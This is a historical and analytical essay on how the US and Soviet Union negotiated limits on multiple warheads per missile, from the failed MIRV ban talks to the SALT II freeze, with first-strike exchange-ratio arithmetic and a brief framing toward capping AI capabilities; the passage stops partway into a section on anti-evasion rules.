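# Limits on warheads per missile, from SALT II to START II, and what they suggest for capping AI capabilities

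## How one missile came to carry several warheads

From 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. Most of these limits were quantitative, capping the number of missiles or bombers. A few were qualitative, restricting what a weapon could be or do, and the most ambitious of these limited the number of separately aimed warheads on one missile. Many strategists thought that putting several such warheads on one missile made war more likely, whatever the total number of warheads, because it gave an advantage to the side that fired first.

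Regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar choice between capping the computing used to train a model, which is a measure of scale, and trying to cap a particular dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The history of warhead limits shows how states tried over many years to restrict a dangerous property directly, starting with a ban that failed.

### The missile and its parts

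A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc, as a thrown stone does. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Negotiators chose that figure because it is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a set of American negotiating papers from 1975. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine.

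Some ICBMs travel on mobile launchers, but most of those in the early treaties stood in silos, vertical concrete shafts with heavy lids. Engineers "hardened" the silos to withstand a nuclear explosion some distance away. An enemy can seldom find a submarine at sea, but it can locate a silo from satellite photographs, and the silo cannot move.

The warhead sits inside a reentry vehicle (RV), a cone with a heat shield that brings it back through the atmosphere. Throw-weight is the weight of everything the boosters deliver: the RVs, the device that dispenses them, and any decoys. A missile with a large throw-weight can carry one very heavy warhead or several lighter ones, and dividing the load this way is called fractionation. The Soviet Union built heavier missiles than the United States. In a secret State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) put the payload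 of the large Soviet SS-9 at seven times that of the Minuteman, the standard American ICBM.

### What happens in flight

On a missile with one warhead, the boosters aim the warhead by shutting down when it has the speed and direction that will carry it to its target. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) need one more stage, which engineers call the bus.

The boosters lift the payload above most of the atmosphere, burn out and drop away, leaving the bus with its RVs, a guidance computer and a set of small motors. The computer works out position and speed from the accelerations that its instruments measure. The bus adjusts its course until it would reach the first target without further thrust. It then releases one RV, which has no engine and falls the rest of the way. The bus fires its motors again to aim for the second target. A velocity change of a few metres per second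 is enough to move the point of impact by kilometres. The bus releases the next RV and repeats the process until it is empty. It may also release decoys along the way. Because the bus carries little fuel, the targets of one missile typically have to lie within a few hundred kilometres of one another.

The warheads on a MIRV can be aimed independently, unlike those on older, cruder multiple-warhead missiles. The American Polaris A-3, an SLBM that entered service in 1964, carried three warheads that came down in a cluster around a single aim point. In the 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, American negotiators proposed counting RVs as independently targetable if the distance between their aim points could vary separately along the line of flight and across it.

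### Why both sides wanted it

According to Spiers, MIRVs had two military uses, to hit more targets and to get through missile defences. Defences were the first concern. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, a ring of radars and interceptor rockets meant to destroy incoming warheads. If each interceptor can stop one RV, the defender has to buy ten interceptors for every ten-RV missile the attacker adds, so the attacker can stay ahead for less money. President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965 (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*), and its backers presented it as a hedge against a larger Soviet ABM system.

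Adding warheads was also cheaper than adding missiles, because a new ICBM needs a silo, a booster and a crew, while extra RVs on an existing missile need none of these. The American force had stayed at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs since 1967, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, an introduction to the 1972 agreement, and the Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year. MIRVs let the United States respond without building new silos. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, put the total at about 2,100 RVs with Minuteman III, the version that carried three, compared with 1,100 without it. Poseidon, a new SLBM, carried ten RVs.

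Soviet planners had more to gain from MIRVs in the long run, since their missiles could carry more weight to divide among warheads. Spiers warned that without an agreement the Soviet Union could have up to 4,600 RVs by the end of the 1970s, 3,300 of them suited to destroying hardened targets. According to a NATO (1973) paper, Moscow saw a MIRV capability as an important political as well as military goal, although the alliance still had no conclusive evidence of a working Soviet system.

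### The ban that the talks did not produce

A ban on MIRVs was easiest to reach before anyone had tested them. A military won't rely on a new missile until it has been flight-tested, and the other side can watch the tests with satellites and radars. Once the missile is deployed, its nose cone hides the RVs, so satellites can't count them. Verifying an agreement not to deploy MIRVs would then have required inspectors at the silos, and the Soviet government refused to admit them.

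Timing made a ban on MIRVs harder from the beginning. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were due to open the following month. Days after the test, Soviet-led forces occupied Czechoslovakia and Washington put off the talks, which did not open until November 1969, in Helsinki. By then the United States had a MIRV close to deployment, some five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* counts this as the only significant harm from the delay. The delay was probably not the only reason the talks failed to ban MIRVs, since Richard Nixon's new administration spent much of 1969 deciding that it did not want a ban.

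Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation, wanted both sides to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no ABM systems. He told the National Security Council that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency calculated that 400 SS-9s carrying eight RVs each would threaten the Minuteman silos with 3,200 accurate warheads, and it thought the Soviet Union could field such missiles by 1978. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, pressed for an immediate halt to testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that it would tie the president's hands. Kieninger, who reconstructs the dispute from American archives, records seven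 MIRV flights of Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and 21 more scheduled for the next twelve months. At Helsinki, Nixon did not let his delegation raise the subject, and the Soviet delegation did not raise it either.

Congress and the press kept asking about a MIRV ban, so the administration needed a position. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970) ordered four negotiating options that March, only one of which prohibited MIRVs. The following month, in Vienna, the American delegation offered a ban on flight testing and deployment that allowed production and required on-site inspection. The Soviet side proposed instead to ban production and deployment, with no inspection and no limit on flight testing.

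Each proposal allowed the step that the government proposing it still needed. The United States had already tested MIRVs, so under its own proposal it could have kept manufacturing and storing them, while the Soviet Union could not have developed one at all. Under the Soviet proposal, Soviet engineers could have run as many flight tests as they needed to catch up, and nobody could have checked from outside whether either side was keeping its promises not to produce or deploy MIRVs. Kissinger's office raised this verification problem in 1972, when it described the Soviet terms as a rejection of the one verifiable approach. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because it ignores how the American terms looked to Moscow.

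An American member of the delegation later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the American proposals were unacceptable on their face. The delegation had asked for permission to add a ban on production while keeping everything else, including the inspection demand, but Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials had since told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even if it meant staying behind. This account is second-hand, and officials looking back on a missed agreement may make their own side look better. Some evidence from the time supports it. In May, Smith (1970) told Nixon in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* that he took the harsh Soviet criticism of the American proposals for a standard bargaining ploy, not a final attitude. However, the Soviet counter-offer would have allowed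 flight testing to continue. Whether Moscow would have given up testing is unknown, because Washington never proposed a ban on terms that Moscow could have accepted.

### The inspection and radar conditions

Inspection was one of several conditions. The others were inspection of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites, limits on improving those missiles, and the dismantling of early-warning radars, according to *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) by Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who co-founded the Stimson Center.

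These demands had a technical basis. The large radars that a missile defence uses to detect warheads at long range take years to build, but interceptors can be added fairly quickly. Spiers feared that a country with many such radars might secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot at warheads, or renounce the treaty and quickly deploy interceptors. An American force without MIRVs would then have trouble getting through. He therefore thought a MIRV ban made sense only with very low limits on missile defence, and that limits on the associated radars would make the whole arrangement easier to verify.

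The argument for inspecting missiles was weaker. Spiers agreed that verifying a ban on deployment alone would require intrusive, random checks of warheads, which he thought were almost certainly not negotiable. He proposed banning flight tests and monitoring for those instead. The ban would have to cover every kind of multiple reentry vehicle, so that neither side could develop a MIRV under another name, and test flights would be confined to announced firings on agreed ranges. The Defense Department disputed his premise that Soviet testing of multiple warheads was still limited enough for this to work. But Kieninger shows that in 1970 both Kissinger's panel of scientists and an outside advisory committee led by John McCloy concluded that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon that demanding inspections exposed the United States to the charge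 of making an unreasonable offer.

In a memoir passage that Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, writes that the Nixon administration hid its refusal to ban multiple warheads behind a condition it knew Moscow could not accept. He remembers Kissinger teasing him in private for being clever enough to propose "banning something you don't have and we already do". Dobrynin was not a neutral witness, and his government's own proposal was no less self-serving, but Kissinger's memoirs come close to confirming his account of the American motive. Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the administration the "positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations", and Krepon reads the offer as a way to deflect the Democrats in Congress who were pressing for a ban.

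### Kissinger's reasons, and his regret

Kissinger also had substantive reasons to oppose a ban. In a May 1969 memorandum, summarised in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), he told Nixon that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet first strike. He also saw MIRVs as the way to offset the 200 to 300 ICBMs and SLBMs that the Soviet Union was deploying each year. His office estimated that the United States could not compete in numbers of missiles until 1978, and MIRVs were its only offensive programme under way when the negotiations began. The Pentagon was also far keener on MIRVs than on missile defence, and a president who gave up both would have faced opposition from his own military.

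Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* notes that some officials were still arguing in early 1971 for a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment, but Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected the idea. The United States had finished its tests in the summer of 1970, and the first Minuteman IIIs were in their silos. The SALT I agreements of 1972 restricted ABM systems tightly and froze the number of missile launchers. The Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, records that they limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. Kissinger's office listed among the agreement's merits that it would interrupt what the Soviet Union was doing and leave the American programme alone.

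The advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them within about two years. In the spring before the tests, Kissinger had proposed a freeze that would have kept MIRVs off Soviet ICBMs while the United States kept its own. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to propose it, according to a telephone transcript that Kieninger cites.

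On 3 December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". Five years later he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would have been better off if they had been able to avoid MIRVs altogether.

Krepon does not accept the suggestion that Kissinger had failed to think the matter through. He points out in Arms Control Wonk that Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 on the danger to American ICBMs once the Soviet Union had its own MIRVs. Krepon is also unpersuaded by Kissinger's claim, in a 1983 article, that Soviet negotiators had ignored American "hints" about a ban, because a government that wants to discuss something so important has no need to hint. Krepon's criticism is hard to answer, and archival records strengthen it by showing that Kissinger received the estimate of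 3,200 Soviet warheads in June 1969. Kissinger seems to have misjudged how long the American lead would last and how little he would have left to trade once it was gone.

Later negotiators therefore had to limit a weapon that both sides already possessed. The main agreements, with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) following SALT, came in this order:

- **1972:** SALT I, signed in Moscow on 26 May.
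- **1974:** Vladivostok accord, reached on 23–24 November.
- **1979:** SALT II, signed in Vienna on 18 June.
- **1991:** START I, signed in Moscow on 31 July.
- **1993:** START II, signed in Moscow on 3 January.
- **2011:** New START, in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026.

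## Why several warheads on a silo-based missile reward striking first

The belief that MIRVs favour the side that fires first rests on comparing how many missiles an attacker uses with how many it destroys in their silos. The attacker uses more missiles than it destroys if every missile carries one warhead, but can destroy far more than it uses if each carries several. Either side can gain this advantage by firing first.

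### The exchange ratio

Suppose that one warhead aimed at a silo destroys it with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacker aims k warheads at the silo, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attack therefore destroys the silo with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Now let each attacking missile carry n warheads and each missile in a silo carry m. One attacking missile has enough warheads for n/k silos and on average destroys a fraction P of them, so

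missiles destroyed per missile spent = nP/k

Attacking one silo costs k warheads and on average destroys mP warheads, so

warheads destroyed per warhead spent = mP/k

Both figures are exchange ratios. Above 1, the attacker destroys more than it spends.

American intelligence estimates of the late 1970s assumed two warheads aimed at each silo. If p is about 0.78, two warheads destroy a silo with probability 0.95, so P/k is 0.475. The table shows the results for two sides with 100 identical missiles each, so n and m are equal.

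| Warheads per missile | Exchange ratio | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 100 | 0 | about 53 |
| 3 | 1.425 | 67 | 33 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.375 | 40 | 60 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.75 | 20 | 80 | 5 |

The break-even point is 1/0.475, or about 2.1 warheads per missile. With one warhead each, the attacker fires all its missiles at half of the silos and has none left against the victim's 53. With ten, it fires a fifth of its missiles and has 80 left against five. In a crisis, each government would know that it could be left with 80 missiles or with five, depending on who fired first, and that the other government knew this too.

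The figure of 2.1 depends on how thorough the attacker wants to be. Firing one warhead at each silo instead of two would destroy 78 of the 100 missiles and lower the break-even point to about 1.3. But the other side could retaliate with the 22 surviving missiles, so a planner who wants to disarm it will usually fire two.

When m is 1, the ratio of warheads destroyed to warheads used is P/k. P cannot exceed 1 and k cannot be less than 1, so no improvement in accuracy can let the attacker destroy more warheads than it uses. This limit was central to the case for a small single-warhead ICBM that the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) made to Ronald Reagan. Reagan had asked the commission, chaired by former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, to settle the future of the American ICBM force.

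### Attack power and target value

The two ratios are equal when both sides have the same missile, but n, the number of warheads on the attacking missile, measures the power to attack, while m, the number on the missile in the silo, measures the value of the target. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) calls these "capability" and "incentive".

Whether losses are counted in missiles or warheads matters for the attack that Americans feared most. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a common assumption of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of the American ICBM force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. That is about 4.5 missiles destroyed for each one used, which fits an attack by SS-18s, the largest Soviet missiles, with ten warheads each. But the American force of 1983 had only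 about two warheads per missile (about 2,150 on 1,047 ICBMs), so an attack using two warheads per silo would have used about as many warheads as it destroyed. Americans were worried about Soviet attack power and about the 1,190 ICBMs that Moscow would have had left. The ten-warhead missiles in Soviet silos were much more valuable targets, because two warheads could destroy ten.

A government can reduce a rival's incentive to strike first without a treaty, by removing warheads from its own missiles. If it takes nine warheads off each of its ten-warhead missiles, the number of warheads an attacker destroys for each one it uses falls from 4.75 to 0.475, even if the attacker keeps all of its own. An analysis on War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website, expresses a target's value as the number of warheads at the target divided by the number needed to destroy it. The United States set out to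 reduce the incentive to strike first in 2010, when it decided to leave a single warhead on each Minuteman III.

Removing warheads from silo-based missiles gives an enemy less reason to attack them, but it also leaves fewer warheads in the silos to retaliate with. If five missiles out of 100 survive an attack, they carry 50 warheads when each has ten and only five when each has one. A country can accept this loss only if it has other weapons that would survive.

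The alternative is to spread the same number of warheads over more missiles. If an attacker uses two warheads per silo, destroying a thousand warheads takes 200 when they are in 100 silos and 2,000 when they are in 1,000 silos. The Scowcroft commission wanted to move in this direction with a smaller missile of about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 tons for the MX, the new American ICBM with ten warheads. It accepted that more missiles would cost more to operate. It also said that earlier arms control had encouraged the opposite, because a limit on launchers encourages each side to put as many warheads as it can on each one. The commission recommended limiting warheads instead.

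### What accuracy and reliability do to the sum

The probability p depends on how close a warhead lands. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. If the warheads scatter evenly around the target and the explosion destroys the silo out to a distance R, then a warhead that works destroys it with probability

q = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

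Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, applied this kind of calculation to a Soviet attack on Minuteman silos. They assumed half-megaton warheads with a CEP of about 250 metres and silos able to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure such a warhead produces out to roughly 300 metres. On these assumptions, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two have an 86 per cent chance.

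Halving the CEP to 125 metres would raise the single-shot figure to 98 per cent. Increasing the explosive yield helps much less, because R grows only with the cube root of the yield. Matching the effect of halving the CEP would take eight times the yield. MIRVs have smaller warheads than the one a missile could carry alone, so they became a threat to silos only when guidance improved.

Some missiles also fail. With reliability r, the chance p is r times q, so it can never exceed r however good the guidance. If reliability is 75 per cent, which Bunn and Tsipis thought plausible for Soviet missiles, two warheads destroy 72 per cent of silos instead of 86. This assumes that the two warheads come from different missiles. If both are on the same missile, a single booster failure loses both, and the figure drops to about 65 per cent. The 95 per cent in the worked example is therefore hard to achieve.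 With a reliability of 85 per cent, it requires half-megaton warheads with a CEP of about 160 metres.

A planner would also have to allow for being wrong about his own weapons. Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000, and that no silo had ever been exposed to a nuclear explosion. Some errors are also shared between warheads. If a map places a whole missile field 20 metres too far south, every warhead sent there misses in the same direction, so using many warheads does not average out the error. The first two columns of the table follow Bunn and Tsipis's results, which leave out these shared errors. The break-even points follow from the exchange formula.

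| Assumptions about the attack | Silos destroyed by two warheads each | Break-even warheads per target missile |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reliability | 86% | 2.3 |
| 75% reliability | 72% | 2.8 |
| Also light interference between warheads | 65% | 3.1 |
| Also bad luck in every other respect | 45% | 4.4 |

Minuteman silos, with about two warheads each, stay below break-even in every row, while a ten-warhead missile stays far above it. Bunn and Tsipis calculated the effect of a Soviet attack on 100 MX missiles in existing silos, as the Scowcroft commission had recommended for the short term. They assigned to each silo one of the 100 very large warheads on Soviet single-warhead missiles, followed by a half-megaton warhead. Even with bad luck for the attacker, 200 Soviet warheads would destroy 770 American ones, an exchange ratio of 3.85. The commission thus proposed building some of the most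 attractive targets in the American arsenal, though in the same report it recommended low-value targets for the long run. It defended the MX as leverage in negotiations and as a way to threaten hardened Soviet targets, and it relied on the difficulty of coordinating a Soviet attack to protect the silos.

### Practical obstacles to an attack

The formula ignores the fact that warheads aimed at the same silo can interfere with one another. Strategists call this fratricide. A nuclear explosion emits radiation that can destroy another warhead up to 800 metres away, so if two arrive together, the first to explode destroys the second. A warhead that arrives some seconds later meets the fireball, violent winds and debris sucked up from the ground. Because it travels at about six kilometres per second, a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it, and particles of that size can take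 20 minutes to fall back. Bunn and Tsipis assumed a gap of ten minutes between waves and fairly mild effects, which lowered the estimated destruction from 72 to 65 per cent, but nobody had tested fratricide and they could offer only rough estimates.

The delay between waves also gives the victim time to fire. A missile climbing slowly out of its silo can pass through dust that would wreck an incoming warhead. At 75 per cent reliability, the first wave would leave at least a quarter of the silos untouched, and if those missiles were launched before the second wave arrived, the attack would destroy only 56 per cent. The attacker might try to trap the missiles in their silos by exploding further warheads above the field at intervals. A third wave would not help much. In the pessimistic case it would raise the destruction from 45 to 57 per cent, and the attacker would use 1,000 more warheads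 to destroy another 250.

The victim need not wait for the first wave to land either. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, and if the victim succeeds in launching on warning, the attacker hits empty silos and the exchange calculation no longer holds. But a leader would have to decide within minutes, on radar and satellite evidence that may be mistaken. Launch on warning therefore makes deliberate attack less likely but accidental war more likely, and the main reason to accept that risk is that the silos are vulnerable.

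American bombers made a Soviet first strike difficult in another way, which the Scowcroft commission stressed. Soviet submarine missiles could hit bomber bases quickly but were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so the Soviets would need their slower ICBMs for that. If they launched both at once, the submarine missiles would explode on American soil more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBMs hit the silos, and the president could launch the American ICBMs without relying on radar evidence alone. If the submarines delayed their launch so that all the missiles arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off.

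These obstacles make a surprise attack in peacetime very unattractive. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of American ICBMs, and that such a gamble, with 20 to 40 million civilian casualties, would almost certainly bring retaliation. The obstacles are less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who already believes that war is coming must choose between striking first and being struck, and even an uncertain advantage may count. Bunn and Tsipis also warned that the protection would be temporary. If the CEP were halved, the same two-warhead attack would destroy over 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos, even allowing for fratricide and bad luck.

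### Why submarines and mobile missiles differ

An attacker cannot aim at a submarine it cannot find, so p is close to zero for a submarine hidden at sea. The exchange ratio therefore stays close to zero however many warheads each missile carries. In 1983 American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads, more than twice as many as the ICBMs did, so much of the American force would have survived even a perfect attack on the silos.

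Some American critics replied, as Podvig describes their argument, that losing the ICBMs would have left the president without weapons accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. He could still have destroyed Soviet cities, but Moscow would have had enough missiles left to destroy American cities, so he might have done nothing. This seems a weak basis for a Soviet attack, because Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on American restraint after tens of millions of American casualties. According to a 1980 intelligence estimate, the remaining American forces could have destroyed over 70 per cent of Soviet economic value.

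Mobile land-based missiles are harder to attack for a similar reason. The attacker has to cover a large area with explosions, which makes k large for every missile at risk, but only if the missiles are dispersed. Hobson, in *The ICBM Basing Question*, found mobile basing stable when the missiles move at random over large areas and vulnerable when they are bunched at known garrisons. Submarines are similarly easy to attack in port. The Scowcroft commission worried that a fleet of a few large submarines, each with around 200 warheads, would offer a small number of very valuable targets if the Soviet Union ever learned to find them, and it recommended research on smaller submarines.

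Submarines used to be poor first-strike weapons as well as poor targets. A missile's guidance system needs accurate data on its starting position and speed, which are easy to measure in a silo but difficult to measure in a moving submarine. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimate that in 1985 one American SLBM warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and two had a 17 per cent chance. Firing two at a silo that held a ten-warhead missile would have destroyed, on average, only 0.86 warheads for each one used. Negotiators therefore had two reasons to treat SLBMs more leniently than ICBMs, and START II later exempted SLBMs from its ban on multiple warheads.

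One of those reasons has largely gone. Lieber and Press put the chance that a modern American SLBM warhead destroys a silo at about 90 per cent, which raises the same exchange ratio to 4.95. They credit better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, reach a similar figure, 86 per cent against the hardest Russian silos, but attribute the recent gain to a new fuze. The older fuze exploded the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead that was going to land long flew past the silo. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, compares it with the planned path and adjusts the height of the explosion. Planners aim slightly beyond the silo, so that warheads that would have overshot explode above it. This roughly triples the killing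 power of each warhead, although the CEP stays at about 100 metres.

Kristensen and his co-authors calculated that aiming two such warheads at each of Russia's 136 ICBM silos would take 272 of the 506 then deployed on American submarines. They added that Russia had at most 15 minutes of warning, about half as much as the United States. The case for limiting submarine missiles less strictly now rests on submarines being poor targets because they are still hard to find. Lieber and Press doubt that this will last and note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Limiting warheads only on land-based missiles makes silos less attractive to attack, but it leaves a large and accurate attacking force at sea.

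Lieber and Press conclude that cutting arsenals further may be dangerous because it leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy, though many supporters of arms control would resist that conclusion. Their point applies most strongly to cuts in the number of silos, because taking warheads off missiles while keeping the silos leaves the number of targets unchanged.

### What Soviet missiles could do

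American fears rested on estimates of Soviet accuracy that outsiders could not check at the time. In *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, a RAND Corporation study, Lambeth (1975) thought the Soviet Union was close to being able to launch a credible disarming strike against Minuteman, and that it could eventually have up to 7,800 reentry vehicles. By 1981 an American intelligence estimate was that Soviet ICBMs could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos with two warheads each, rising to about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. Politicians called the period before new American missiles could arrive the "window of vulnerability".

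Podvig tested these estimates against the papers, now at Stanford, of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The first Soviet MIRVed missiles, deployed from 1974, had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres, while American intelligence had assumed about 470 and later 400. The Soviet Union began testing improved versions in 1977. American analysts credited these with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. The Soviet government did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed the first in 1988.

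These small differences have a large effect because the formula squares accuracy. With half-megaton warheads, a lethal radius of 300 metres and the 85 per cent reliability that Podvig assumes, two warheads per silo destroy about 19 per cent of silos at a CEP of 700 metres and 53 per cent at 370. In Podvig's own model, which uses somewhat softer silos and the actual mix of Soviet missiles, the Soviet force in 1991 barely reaches the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. He probably still overestimates the attacker's capability, because his model ignores fratricide and the Soviet test range was shorter than a wartime flight.

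The Soviet Union had the more valuable missiles, and its silos were weaker than Americans believed. In 1979 about 40 per cent of them could withstand no more than 150 psi, and the strongest were built for 1,500 psi. American estimates ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 psi. Podvig calculates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have been available after an American first strike, and that this number fell as the United States deployed more accurate missiles.

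Podvig's article did not surprise specialists. Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008) called the outlines of the story "familiar enough", and Bunn and Tsipis had argued 25 years earlier that the threat was exaggerated. Podvig added Soviet data from the papers of an official who dealt with the defence industry. His numbers on accuracy and silo strength are hard to dispute without better documents. His conclusion that Moscow did not seek a first-strike capability is less secure, because such papers are a better guide to missiles than to war plans. But other evidence supports it. The Soviet Union spent heavily on hardening missiles so that they could be launched after an attack, and in 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate.

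### Whether MIRVs can make retaliation safer

*In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Podvig, 2021) goes further and argues that MIRVs in silos can improve stability. In July 1969, after a long dispute with the military and part of the defence industry, Soviet leaders decided to build their strategy around retaliating after an attack. They expected to lose most of their missiles. If only a handful of 200 heavy missiles survived, it was better for each to carry ten warheads than one. A government that plans on losing most of its missiles feels little pressure to use them first, and in Podvig's view the Soviet Union did not need to launch on warning. From the 1980s, it could instead launch after detecting nuclear explosions on its territory but before every silo had been hit.

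Both this argument and the usual case against MIRVs follow from the same formula. If the number of silos is fixed, putting more warheads on each missile leaves more surviving warheads, as in the earlier comparison of 50 with five, but it also increases the attacker's reward. The Soviet number was nearly fixed, because SALT I had frozen the construction of new silos and hardening the old ones was expensive. If a country can choose how many silos to have, the argument for MIRVs is much weaker, because spreading the same warheads over more silos would leave as many survivors on average and require a much larger attack.

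Podvig's argument also depends on strategy, which the other side cannot see. He says that multiple warheads on American ICBMs would be destabilising, because American plans call for destroying the enemy's missiles. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives this some support. It says that American officials turned to MIRVs in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union was building more silos than the United States had Minuteman missiles to target. But the same missiles can serve a plan to destroy the enemy's missiles or a plan without that aim, and Soviet officers inferred the same intent from American missiles that Americans inferred from Soviet ones. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they studied satellite photographs of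 American silos, found them poorly protected and close together, and concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

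## SALT II: no missile type may carry more warheads than it had been tested with

When Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, both countries had hundreds of MIRVed missiles in service and neither was prepared to give them up. The negotiators settled for a freeze, under which neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had already carried in a test flight. The freeze let the Soviet Union keep its ten-warhead missiles, so the incentive to strike first that such missiles create remained, but it barred raising the number to 20 or 30 per missile.

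The negotiators based the limit on flight tests because, as in 1970, only during these tests could each side count the other's RVs without inspectors, using its own satellites, radars and listening posts ("national technical means"). The limit had to come before any tests with more warheads. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) warned that once the Soviet Union had run a series of such tests, it would be difficult and perhaps impossible to verify that it had not deployed the larger numbers.

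### The frozen numbers

Article IV, paragraph 10 of SALT II, published as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), sets the rule for existing ICBMs, with 1 May 1979 as the cut-off date. In an agreed statement attached to that paragraph, the two governments listed the most RVs that each MIRVed type had carried in a test. The table also gives the limit for each missile, with NATO names for Soviet missiles in brackets.

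| Missile | Country | Based in | Most RVs tested | Limit under SALT II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Silos | 7 | 3 |
| RS-16 (SS-17) | Soviet Union | Silos | 4 | 4 |
| RS-18 (SS-19) | Soviet Union | Silos | 6 | 6 |
| RS-20 (SS-18) | Soviet Union | Silos | 10 | 10 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarines | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarines | 7 | 14 |
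| RSM-50 (SS-N-18) | Soviet Union | Submarines | 7 | 14 |

Minuteman III had a lower limit than its tests would have allowed. The United States had tested it with seven RVs but had never deployed it with more than three. In a separate understanding, it promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three while the treaty lasted. Without that promise, it could have raised the load on its 550 Minuteman IIIs from 1,650 warheads to 3,850. A freeze at tested numbers favors the side that has tested its missiles with the most warheads, so it can leave considerable room to add warheads later.

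The rule for submarine missiles was looser. Paragraph 12 allowed any SLBM to carry up to 14 RVs, the number that the United States had tested on Poseidon. The list gives Trident C-4 seven RVs, although its designers had planned for eight, because seven was the most it had carried in a test by May 1979. A new ICBM in that position would have been held to seven, but Trident could still carry eight because its limit was 14. Soviet designers had the same freedom, and their next large submarine missile, the SS-N-20, carried ten.

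Each side could also test and deploy one new type of "light" ICBM, which in practice meant one no heavier than the SS-19. Paragraph 11 capped it at ten RVs, the most any ICBM on either side had carried and the number the United States wanted for the MX. The limit could be lower, because an agreed statement limited the new missile to the largest number it had carried by its 25th launch, or by the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Paragraph 13 applied the cap of ten to air-launched ballistic missiles, which neither side had in service.

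### Rules against evasion

A government can easily get around a limit on RVs per missile type if it can decide for itself what counts as a type, a release or a MIRV. Much of the treaty's length comes from agreed statements defining such terms.

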